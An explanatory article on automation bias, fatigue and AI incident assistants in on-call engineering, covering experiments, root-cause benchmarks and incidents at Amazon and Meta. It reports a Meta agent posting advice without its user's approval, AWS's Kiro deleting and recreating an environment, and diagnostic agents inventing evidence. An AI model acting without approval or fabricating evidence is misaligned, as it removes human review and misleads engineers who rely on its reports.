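# Automation Bias and Fatigue in On-Call Engineers Who Receive AI Suggestions

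## On-call work, AI suggestions and the main kinds of error

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call. For a set period, often a week, one engineer must respond at any hour when a service fails. The failure is called an *incident*, and an alert that demands an immediate response is a *page*. Many companies now also use an *AI incident assistant*, which investigates the incident and reports a likely cause, proposes a fix or carries one out. These assistants are fast but vary in accuracy, so the engineer has to catch their mistakes, sometimes within minutes of waking up.

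Psychologists have studied how people handle faulty automated advice since the 1990s, mostly in aviation, process control and medicine. Sleep research is much older. Very few experiments combine the two, and there appears to be no controlled trial of sleep-deprived on-call engineers working with an AI assistant. Most conclusions about tired engineers are therefore inferred from studies of students, pilots and nurses, and some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

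### One incident, from page to review

In an invented example, Dana is on call for an online shop. She went to bed at midnight, and at 3:12 a.m. her phone goes off because more than 5% of checkout attempts have been failing for ten minutes. She acknowledges the page, which stops it from passing to a colleague, and opens her laptop.

Dana first has to judge how bad the problem is and whether to wake anyone else. Then she has to diagnose the cause, which for checkout errors could be a new release, an overloaded database, an outside payment company or an expired certificate, among other things. Next she needs a fix. Engineers treat stopping the harm and repairing the fault as separate tasks. Undoing the latest release (a "rollback") or restarting a service may end the incident long before anyone finishes the *root cause analysis*, the work of finding the fault that started it. Dana watches the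 error rate to see whether the fix holds, then goes back to bed. A few days later her team writes a postmortem, a review of what happened and what to change.

AI can be used at each of these points. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a fairly complete version at Google (SRE is site reliability engineering, the company's name for the job of keeping services running). One system intercepts the alert and has about two minutes to query monitoring data, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents before it attaches its findings. Another offers a single hypothesis about the cause, with steps for checking it. A third, AI Operator, picks a remedy, waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and starts a new investigation if it does not. When the engineer declares the incident over, the software suggests a record of which fix worked, which the engineer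 can accept, change or reject. Google uses those responses to evaluate its AI agents, so a tired engineer who accepts a wrong record could also make that evaluation less accurate.

Dana sees the assistant's note before she has typed anything. It lists release 412 of the payment service as the probable cause, because errors began at 3:02, four minutes after the release started going out. The suggested action is a rollback. The times are correct, but the release didn't cause the errors. A nightly reporting job started at 3:00 and took up nearly all the database's connections. Dana could discover the mistake from other screens, which show that checkout fails equally often on the half of the servers that have the release and the half that don't, and that the database hit its connection limit at 3:02.

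A rollback will not fix this, though it may seem to for a few minutes because restarting the payment service frees some connections. It will also undo release 412's fix for a bug that charged customers twice. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI-generated changes follow one another quickly, going back to the last good version can remove fixes made since then.

Older kinds of automation also complicate on-call work. In his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, an incident manager at Chime, points out that by the time a page arrives, automatic remedies have often already masked the problem or tried to solve it. For example, a system may have added servers on its own and so flooded another service with requests. The engineer then has to work out both the original fault and what the automation did about it.

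### Reporting a cause, proposing a fix, carrying it out

If Dana's assistant only names release 412 as the likely cause, she still has to decide what to do and type the commands. If it also makes a *remediation suggestion*, such as "roll back", she does the rollback by hand. If it can carry out the rollback itself, she only has to press a button. The point where the system waits for her to press it is called an *approval step*.

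Google grades its systems from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where the system manages an incident from start to finish. An assistant that reports causes or suggests fixes is at level 1, since a person still decides and acts. At level 2, the assistant acts once a person has approved the plan. From level 3 upwards, the system acts without approval, at first only in well-defined cases, and Dana might sleep through the incident. AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and at level 3 for minor incidents.

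In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), students followed a wrong diagnosis at similar rates however much of the job the aid did. Fifty-six engineering students, in four groups of 14, ran the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and repaired its faults. One group worked unaided. The other groups had an aid that diagnosed the fault, an aid that also listed the right actions, or an aid that performed those actions once the student confirmed. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Six students followed the wrong diagnosis in the first aided group, seven in the second and five in the third. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

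Having an aid made a large difference. The experiment detected no effect from the kind of aid, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate one. On the most complex faults, however, students whose aid did the repair skipped more of the necessary checks, mainly those that required them to try something on the system instead of reading a value. Many software checks also require this. Dana can compare two halves of a server fleet on one chart, but to find out whether a particular server is at fault, she may have to take it out of service and wait.

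### Bias, complacency, and the errors they lead to

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Dana shows it if she reads the note, then looks only at release 412, its code and its author, and never opens the database charts. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Suppose the shop has a tool that automatically restarts stuck programs, and one restart in twenty loses customers' orders. An engineer who stops reading the tool's log after a quiet month is complacent. It would not be complacent to leave some restarts unchecked if the tool almost never failed and did little harm when it did.

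Both terms describe ways of working that can continue for a long time without consequences because the automation is usually right. Errors appear when it is wrong. A *commission error* means following wrong automated advice, as when Dana approves the rollback. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the automation did not report it. If refunds have also stopped but the assistant's note covers only checkout, Dana may close the incident with refunds still down.

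*Verification* means checking a suggestion against independent evidence before acting on it. It is the obvious defence against commission errors, but it helps less with omissions because there is no suggestion to check. To catch those, the engineer has to look at the rest of the system. Verification also takes time, during which customers cannot pay. If a rollback is quick and easy to reverse, trying it first can be a reasonable gamble, and a wrong guess is not necessarily a sign of bias.

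### The flight-simulation experiment

Much of this vocabulary comes from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In 1999, they and Mark Burdick of NASA published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment on whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have caught without one.

Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone, 100 events in all. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others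 it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

In *Automation*, a detailed report to NASA on the experiment, Skitka writes that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Across all 100 events the aid still helped a little, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. That is a fair argument for having the aid if every error does equal harm, but in a running service one wrong action can do more harm than many slow ones.

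The aided students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it erred more often made fewer errors, and those who felt they could hand responsibility over to it made more, but these are correlations among 39 people.

In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka attributes automation bias partly to a liking for short cuts. The article also cites deference to the computer as an authority and "social loafing", the habit of working less hard in a group, with the computer as the other member. It describes a trial in which professional pilots flew a simulated route after the experimenters reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides a warning message. Virtually all of them shut down an engine because of a false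 fire message alone, then stated in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to go on.

These percentages are unlikely to hold for on-call engineers. The students had about ten seconds to use contrary evidence that was on the same screen, while Dana has minutes but must gather her evidence from several tools. The students also had little at stake. The comparison between groups carries over better than the rates do. Students with an automated aid missed the same events on the same gauges far more often than students without one.

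### How attention links complacency to bias

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of a shift of attention away from the evidence that would expose an automated mistake. Researchers had studied complacency mainly in people monitoring automatic processes, and automation bias mainly in people taking advice.

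In their account, a person comes to the job with some readiness to under-check, which depends on that person's attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the automation has been. Whether this readiness leads to actual neglect depends on the situation, above all on how many other tasks compete for attention, and on the person's own state. Each time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping becomes a little more natural, while a visible failure makes it less so. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures of the aid had stronger effects than a run of correct advice.

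Attention can also fail even when people look at the right information. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first capsule experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Students who caught the error spent longer on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a commission error can occur when people check too little, see the contradiction but discount it, or look at it without taking it in. A log can therefore show an engineering team that Dana opened the database chart, but not whether she understood it.

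### Four conditions that pass for fatigue

The fatigue that engineers complain of after a bad week on call can be any of at least four conditions, or several at once. These conditions may affect verification differently.

*Sleep loss* is impairment from long wakefulness or too little sleep. It lasts until the person sleeps properly. It makes sustained attention harder, so it should impair a long check across several dashboards more than a glance at one number. However, people usually know they are short of sleep and can try to compensate.

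*Sleep inertia* is the temporary impairment that follows waking, and an engineer can have it even after a full night's rest. It is worst right after waking and then wears off. An assistant that takes two minutes to produce a hypothesis delivers it when Dana is least able to judge it and may be too groggy to notice her own impairment. Half an hour later, she might see a flaw in it at once.

High workload can affect engineers who are fully awake. With three alerts open and a manager wanting an update, an engineer may be able to check a suggestion but not get round to it, because verification takes time from other tasks. Time pressure is a related problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* reports two experiments in which time pressure made decisions worse, and an aid reduced the harm only when its advice came after the person's own assessment.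 Incident assistants tend to give their hypothesis first, attached to the alert that wakes the engineer.

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in response to alerts when many of them are false, repeated or unimportant. It is more a learned response than a physical state, so a night's sleep will not remove it. An engineer who has seen forty useless notifications may ignore the next suggestion even though it is correct. The same engineer may also start approving suggestions without reading them if the system keeps asking for approval.

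For Dana at 3:12 the first two matter most, and they lead to opposing predictions. One is that tired people check less, because they have less energy for the effort it takes and a ready-made answer lets them avoid it. The other is that tired people check more, because they know they are impaired, distrust their own judgement and want to avoid a mistake. An experiment with people awake for more than 20 hours found that they checked more, which surprised the researchers.

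The psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control allows for both predictions. It holds that people under strain protect the goal that matters most to them and neglect lesser ones. If Dana regards verification as part of fixing the fault, the theory predicts that she will keep doing it and neglect something else, such as updating her colleagues. If she regards it as an extra step that delays her return to bed, the theory predicts that she will drop it first. The second prediction also depends on her knowing that she is impaired, which is more likely after a long day awake than in the first minute after a page. Even if Dana checks more, she may open every chart and, like the 11 students, still miss what is on it.

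## How often AI incident assistants are right

How carefully Dana should check her assistant's note depends partly on how often such notes are wrong. In public tests in 2026, the leading systems scored between about 45% and 78%, and much of that spread probably comes from differences between the tests. Most of the available figures for live incidents come from companies that sell the assistants.

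### From an alert to a written diagnosis

A large service records far more data than a language model can read at once, so an assistant works by searching. A program gives the model the alert, the model writes a query, and the program runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next query. This repeats until the model writes a conclusion or reaches a limit on steps.

Assistants get most of their evidence from metrics (numbers tracked over time, such as the error rate), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (records of one customer's request as it moves from service to service). They also look up recent releases, written repair instructions (runbooks) and notes on earlier incidents. The monitoring company Datadog says its assistant, Bits AI SRE, reads the alert's message and any linked runbook, checks past investigations of the same alert and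 runs some exploratory queries. It then generates several hypotheses about the cause and tests them by querying more data.

Suppose Dana's assistant lists the changes of the past hour, which include release 412, and finds two old incidents in which a payment release broke checkout. These suggest that release 412 is the cause, so the assistant queries the error rate around the release, finds that the errors began soon afterwards, and writes its note. Every step is reasonable, but the last query is a weak test, because the chart would look the same if the database had run out of connections for some other reason. Comparing servers with and without the release would have been a stronger test, but the assistant never did this.

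### Results from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Toufique Ahmed, Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues tested GPT models on more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft. The models had each incident's title and summary but no logs or metrics. Over 70% of the on-call engineers who rated the suggestions gave them at least three out of five for usefulness. The ratings measure whether engineers liked the suggestions, which can be useful without being right. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes Microsoft's finding as one about plausible hypotheses.

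Meta published a stricter figure in 2024 for a system that searched for the code change behind a failure. Simple rules cut thousands of recent changes to a few hundred, and a language model then ranked those. Meta tested the system on past investigations, using only what engineers knew at the start. The responsible change was among the top five suggestions 42% of the time, so in most investigations an engineer could have checked all five without finding the cause.

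Researchers outside these companies could not repeat such tests because the incidents were private. Xu and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with *OpenRCA*, a public benchmark of 335 failures from three enterprise software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes the task as finding one or two root causes within a 30-minute window. For each cause, the AI must identify the component, the reason it failed and the time the fault began. The best early score was 11.34%, from an agent built for the task.

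### Scores in 2026

Scores on OpenRCA have since risen about fourfold. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, ran the benchmark with newer models in August. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 31.8% inside the agent that Xu and colleagues had built, and 44.9% inside Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. The open model GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher in Codex, at 46.1%. Other combinations did much worse, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 25.9% in Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4 scoring 20.2% in Codex. On the same incidents, a company's AI assistant could therefore be right nearly half the time or only a fifth of the time, depending on the model and agent it uses.

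Assistants can also become more accurate with experience of a particular system. Huang and colleagues built an extra layer that draws lessons from earlier diagnoses, both right and wrong, and keeps only the lessons that pass a test. Average accuracy across four models and two benchmarks rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. An assistant may therefore be least accurate in its first weeks, before engineers have learned how it tends to behave.

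A second benchmark covers Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run programs across multiple servers. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) contains 59 incidents, each a saved snapshot of alerts, logs and other records. The assistant submits a list of the components at fault. If it misses any of them, it scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so listing the one component at fault and one that isn't scores 50%. In May the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%. By 28 November the leader on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* was GPT-5.6 Sol with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. A model could reach 56% by listing exactly the right components in a little over half the incidents, or by finding them all in nearly every incident but often adding a wrong one, so these scores are not the share of incidents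 solved.

Other tests found higher accuracy. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on two demonstration systems, and the best accuracy was 78% on one and 68% on the other. In October, *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) reported 80 correct diagnoses out of 105 (76.2%), with a median time of 14.6 seconds. In that pipeline, a program collected the evidence and listed possible answers, and a system called Jev chose among them. No language-model agent was involved. Choosing from a list is easier than an open search, and Jev cannot pick a cause the program left off the list.

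### How investigations go wrong

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) examined the reasoning of six open models in 48,000 simulated runs to see why they failed. The models were given alerts from a single known fault and a map of the dependencies between the system's parts, and were asked for three ranked hypotheses. The best model included the right location and type of fault among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases on an easier system and 9% on a harder one. On the easier system, its first hypothesis alone was right 31% of the time, so asking for three added little.

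Those models were small and are now old, so the percentages are out of date, but the list of mistakes has dated less. Riddell and colleagues defined 16 types of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled runs and found the labelling highly reliable. The average run contained about five types of failure. The most widespread was unsupported claims, in which the models invented evidence, drew conclusions from evidence that was too weak, put causes after their effects, or linked events with no connection in the data.

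Other failures were better predictors of a wrong answer. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when the model settled on one hypothesis too early, kept repeating itself, chose its evidence arbitrarily or held on to a claim that later evidence contradicted. These are correlations, and a difficult incident might cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Even so, they are a problem for Dana, who can notice that a note cites no evidence but can't tell from a two-line summary that the assistant never considered the database.

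Most models did better when the researchers withheld the traces, which were bulky and noisy. When given traces, the models tended to focus on which service had called which and neglect other connections, such as two programs running on the same machine. Dana's incident depends on such a connection, because the reporting job and the shop share a database but never call each other.

Newer systems still make some of these mistakes. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports that the OpenRCA agent often leaves files unopened and tends to choose the first anomaly it finds. Atomicwork (2026), which sells software for IT help desks, tested current models on 89 help-desk tasks and found that they often stopped at a plausible explanation without checking it.

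Huang and colleagues describe one such failure. Response times in a telecom system jumped at about 02:15, and the agent correctly identified the period of the failure. It then attributed the problem to a network-error counter on one host because that counter had risen the most, although it was always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container (a packaged program with its own share of a server), where the rise was smaller but the normal level was close to zero. Anyone who had worked on the system for a few months would probably have ignored the counter.

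People can make the same mistake. At a large cloud company, an engineer saw active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 during an incident and diagnosed a database fault. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that the database fix had not worked. Processor use in another container had risen from 1.6% to 98%, and the drop in sessions was incidental. A benchmark score of 46% therefore does not show that an assistant is worse than the engineer it advises. A fair comparison would give both the same incidents and the same amount of time.

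### Why a live incident is different

By the time an incident enters a benchmark, someone has confirmed the failure, saved the data and written down the answer. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, list several ways live evidence is worse. Companies keep only a sample of their traces, store metrics as averages and lose some logs, and clocks on different machines show different times. In Dana's incident, a clock that was five minutes off could make the errors appear to start before the release, or make a harmless release appear to have caused them.

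Evidence also changes while people work on an incident, which cannot happen in a saved snapshot. For example, restarting the payment service would briefly hide the shortage of database connections, so an assistant that started investigating just then would get healthier database readings than one that started earlier.

Runbooks and internal documents also go out of date, and the assistant may treat an old page as current, as happened at Amazon with an outdated internal wiki. Past incidents are a more reliable guide, but only if the failure has occurred before. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that 36.2% of incidents with a recorded troubleshooting guide occurred at least twice, so nearly two thirds had no earlier occurrence to learn from.

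Engineers sometimes disagree about the root cause of an incident. Zhao and colleagues define it as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on, and they note that several conditions may produce an incident together. In Dana's case, one colleague might blame the reporting job, another the low connection limit, and a third the decision to let reports and checkout share a database. All three would have a point, but a benchmark's designers have to choose one answer in advance, and an assistant that gives either of the others is marked wrong.

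Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* also argues that benchmarks largely miss the hardest parts of the work. Traversal has an interest in the argument because it sells its own assistant, but the objection is sound. Testing on real incidents partly addresses it. Datadog worked with hundreds of its own teams to collect and label incidents for such tests. Replaying these incidents provides realistic faults, but whoever builds the test still decides in hindsight which data to save.

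If most of a company's alerts are routine, an assistant could be more accurate on live alerts than on a benchmark of difficult test faults, but there is no controlled comparison. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could act on a service. Neither of those two had been through a controlled trial in production that measured recovery and harm.

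### What an explanation and a confidence level are worth

Assistants usually explain their diagnoses, and a clear explanation with times and charts is persuasive, but a language model can write one just as easily for a wrong diagnosis. Correct diagnoses can also lack support. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. *DataTrace* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to the original benchmark, where a large share of the correct identifications were not properly grounded.

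In the telecom case, by contrast, the diagnosis was wrong but the evidence was real. The error counter existed and had made the largest jump, so an engineer who checked only whether the cited evidence was genuine would have approved the diagnosis. The same goes for the times in Dana's note. In the summary of his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction. He says AI is extremely good at reading logs and traces but still has trouble separating causes from coincidences.

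A longer investigation doesn't always produce a better result either. On ITBench-AA in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 steps per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 steps and scored 46%. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that investigated too long tended to add symptoms and other incorrect causes to their lists of suspected causes.

A stated confidence level would be more useful if it were *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 80% of the diagnoses marked 80% certain turned out to be right. An engineer could then check the less certain diagnoses most closely. ITBench-AA scores only the list of components and OpenRCA grades only the final answer. Neither measures calibration, so good evidence on how well incident assistants are calibrated is scarce.

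In 2023, researchers at Microsoft developed PACE-LM, a method for scoring confidence in AI diagnoses. GPT-4 first judged whether similar past incidents gave enough information to assess a diagnosis, and then whether the diagnosis was sound. A further step adjusted the combined rating. The resulting confidence scores were better calibrated, which suggests that calibration is possible but takes deliberate work and a stock of past incidents. A percentage that a model writes at the end of its note may not be as reliable. Better calibration also doesn't guarantee that engineers will use the scores well.

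A team can also measure the assistant's accuracy on each type of alert. ResolveAI offers a mode where its assistant records what it would have done while engineers handle the page as usual, so that they can grade it afterwards. This is a sensible precaution, but it takes a long time. If an assistant gets 20 alerts of one type right in a row, its true error rate on that type could still be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a team may never see 20 alerts for a rare type of failure.

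### SRE-1 and other company figures

ResolveAI announced SRE-1, a model trained specifically to find the causes of production alerts, on 19 November 2026. The company trained an open model with 27 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever succeeds. During training, every tool returned only data from up to the moment of the alert, so the model could not see how the incident ended. In the company's own tests on 49 difficult live cases, each run five times, the pass rate of a single investigation rose from 6.9% to 38.8%. The company also reports that five SRE-1 investigations combined matched the strongest general model it tested, at lower cost.

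In a separate test, ResolveAI compared its full product with general coding agents on 178 alerts whose causes engineers had verified. The product solved about twice as many as the agents did. On the hardest third of the alerts, its root-cause score was 15% to 25% higher. ResolveAI says its lead was widest on the hardest alerts, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless they measure different things.

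The same announcement cites customers who report root-cause accuracy of "up to 95%". This and the 38.8% could both be true, because "up to" describes the best result and the 49 cases were hard ones. The difference matters to the on-call engineer because ResolveAI's product closes the alerts it can handle and passes the others to her with its investigation attached. If an assistant is right about 95% of 80 routine alerts and 39% of 20 hard ones, it is right about 84 of the 100. But if it closes the routine alerts itself, the engineer sees only the 20 hard ones, and the attached diagnosis is right for about eight of them. An engineer who has heard that the assistant is 84% accurate will trust it far too much on the alerts she receives.

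Claims about repair time need even more care. ResolveAI credits its product with a tenfold improvement in mean time to resolution, again based on customers' reports. ResolveAI wrote on its website that DoorDash's advertising engineers had resolved incidents up to 87% faster, but in its May 2026 release it described 87% as the largest cut in the time DoorDash took to find the root cause. These are different claims, because finding the cause is only part of resolving an incident. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) advertises an assistant that found the cause of a single incident 3.5 times faster.

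An average saving can also hide the time lost to wrong diagnoses. Suppose a right diagnosis saves 20 minutes and acting on a wrong one wastes 30, about as long as the engineer at the cloud company spent on the database. The assistant then saves time overall only if it is right more than 60% of the time. If the engineer instead spends five minutes checking every suggestion and catches all the wrong ones, a right diagnosis saves 15 minutes and a wrong one wastes five. The assistant then needs to be right only more than 25% of the time. The leading OpenRCA scores of August 2026 lie between those two thresholds.

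## Engineers who followed wrong AI advice at Amazon and Meta

In March 2026 Amazon and Meta each confirmed that an engineer had acted on wrong advice from an AI tool and that an incident had followed. In both cases the AI only gave an answer, and a person made the change. These are commission errors, like Dana's rollback. Neither company has said whether the engineer was on call, tired or in a hurry, so the cases provide no evidence about the effect of fatigue.

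### Amazon's outdated wiki

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a count of four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week at the start of March. During one of them, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector.

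A few days later, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for Amazon's weekly retail technology meeting. The note referred to a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that single faults had done widespread damage. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully worked out safeguards. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

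Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the outages. It said that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools, and that in that one an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines did, because they cover different periods. Amazon's correction is about a few outages in one week, while the note was about a trend over months. One incident that week could have involved AI, and AI-assisted changes could also have contributed to earlier ones. The newspaper's documents establish that managers responsible for the site saw such changes as a factor, at least in a draft, but not which outages AI contributed to, since the note named none. Amazon's statement establishes that an engineer followed wrong AI advice, which the company had little reason to invent. But it is the only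 public source for the wiki case, and it describes what happened in one sentence.

That sentence does not identify the outage. Roytburg's headline blames the advice for the website's crash, but Amazon attributed the six-hour outage to a "software code deployment" and did not connect it to the advice in its statement. The type of tool is also uncertain. Roytburg's 12 March quotation of the statement has "agent" where the statement now has "AI tool".

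Amazon also said that the cause of the incident was "unrelated to AI", because the real fault lay in systems that let a user error spread further than it should have. Zhao and colleagues described this kind of disagreement about root causes. The wrong advice led to the error, and weak limits in the systems let it spread. A company repairing its systems has good reason to focus on those limits, because they also contain mistakes made without AI. But anyone studying how engineers treat AI advice also needs to know about the wrong advice.

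### Five places to catch the error

A check could have stopped the Amazon error at the source, in the AI's answer, when the engineer read the answer or made the change, or by limiting what the change could affect. Too few details are public to tell which of these checks existed and failed, but an invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose Dana's company wiki lists a setting as affecting only the staff discount page. Last year a colleague made checkout depend on the same setting but did not update the wiki. Dana asks an AI tool whether she can safely switch the setting off, and it answers yes, with a link to the wiki entry.

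The colleague could have corrected the page, but most companies have thousands of such pages, many with nobody responsible for them. The tool could have displayed the page's age or looked for newer evidence in the code. Dana could have checked the answer too, but following the link would not have helped, because the answer came from that page and matched it. She needed a source independent of the wiki, such as the current code or the colleague's memory. Amazon described the advice as "inferred", so the real page may not have stated it outright, and a careful reading might have raised a doubt.

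The remaining checks can work even if no one notices that the advice is wrong. A second engineer might remember last year's change. If Dana switches the setting off on one server first, checkout fails for a few customers instead of all of them. Amazon's explanation suggests a weakness at this stage. The company says it has dealt with the problem and updated its internal guidance, but gives no details. Guidance works only if the next engineer remembers it while reading the AI's answer, which is hard for someone who has just woken up.

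### Meta's forum answer

The technology news site The Information first reported the Meta incident, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, which summarises The Information's article, the employee who asked the question then followed the agent's advice.

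For almost two hours, Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that there is no evidence that anyone exploited the access, and a Meta spokesperson said "no user data was mishandled".

The agent did less than some retellings imply. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) gives the fullest account of who did what. In it, the spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, says that the agent took no action apart from answering a question. The Information's opening sentence had described an agent "taking action without approval" that led to the exposure. The unapproved action was the forum post, but a hurried reader could easily think the agent changed the access controls itself.

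Nobody has published the question, the answer or the agent's sources, so outsiders cannot tell whether a bad source caused the mistake. The agent should have sent its answer only to the engineer who had consulted it. That engineer might have spotted the mistake or might have passed the answer on unchanged. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer meant to post it anyway. Because the agent posted the answer directly, the engineer had no chance to review it first, and the employee who had asked the question is the only person known to have judged the advice before acting on it.

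That employee knew the answer came from a machine. Clayton pointed to a disclaimer in the footer and to the employee's own reply in the thread. The label did not prevent this error, just as a warning did not protect most of the students in the flight-simulation experiment. One case cannot show how often labels fail, because an employee who reads a disclaimer and then checks the advice does not cause a SEV1.

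The reports do not describe what the employee changed, whether a colleague reviewed it, or why one change could expose so much data. Engadget says Meta's internal report also pointed to other, unspecified problems behind the breach. If so, the bad advice was only part of the explanation, as it was at Amazon.

### Could a colleague have given the same advice?

Clayton argued that a human could also have posted inaccurate advice, and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on it had known better or "did other checks". The first point is true, since engineers gave each other wrong answers on forums long before language models existed. A company that can lose control of sensitive data through one bad answer has a problem whether a person or an AI wrote it.

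The Verge replied that a person might have tested the advice further, or thought harder, before sharing it. Employees also usually know something about a colleague's experience and can ask how sure they are, and people tend to say when they are guessing. But a colleague might also have been busy or confidently wrong. To settle the matter, Meta would have to compare how often human and AI answers on its forum are wrong and how often employees act on each, but it has not published such a comparison.

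Clayton's remark about other checks is harder to apply, because after an incident someone can nearly always name a check that would have prevented it. The employee had to decide beforehand whether to check this answer, possibly after many AI answers that had turned out fine. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, drew the more practical conclusion that the agent could cause a breach without special access, as long as a person trusted its output. A company remains exposed to this kind of error if it restricts what its AI can do but not what one employee can do on the AI's advice.

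### The Kiro disruption at AWS

In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and it went on to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. This caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their cloud costs.

TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper's account came from four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. The same sources described an earlier outage involving another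 assistant, Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let the AI "resolve an issue without intervention". This sounds closer to on-call work than the wiki or forum cases do.

Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one region, and prompted no customer enquiries. Afterwards it required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

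The explanation is sound but incomplete, because permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without permission, and a person with the same permission could have deleted it too. But an engineer making the change by hand might never have considered deleting a live environment.

It is also unclear what the engineers decided. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. If it did so in December and an engineer agreed, the disruption was a commission error with an approval step, which is level 2 on Google's scale. If someone had turned the requests off, Kiro was working at level 3 and the engineers had no suggestion to judge. The published accounts are consistent with either possibility. In the wiki and forum cases, a person had to read the advice and carry it out, so they at least had a chance to check it.

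Amazon's statements about the earlier outage are also hard to reconcile. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, quotes the company as blaming user error "in both instances". In its later statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Perhaps it meant that the other event affected only internal systems, since it had told the newspaper that no customer-facing AWS service was involved.

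### A fuller account of one wrong approval

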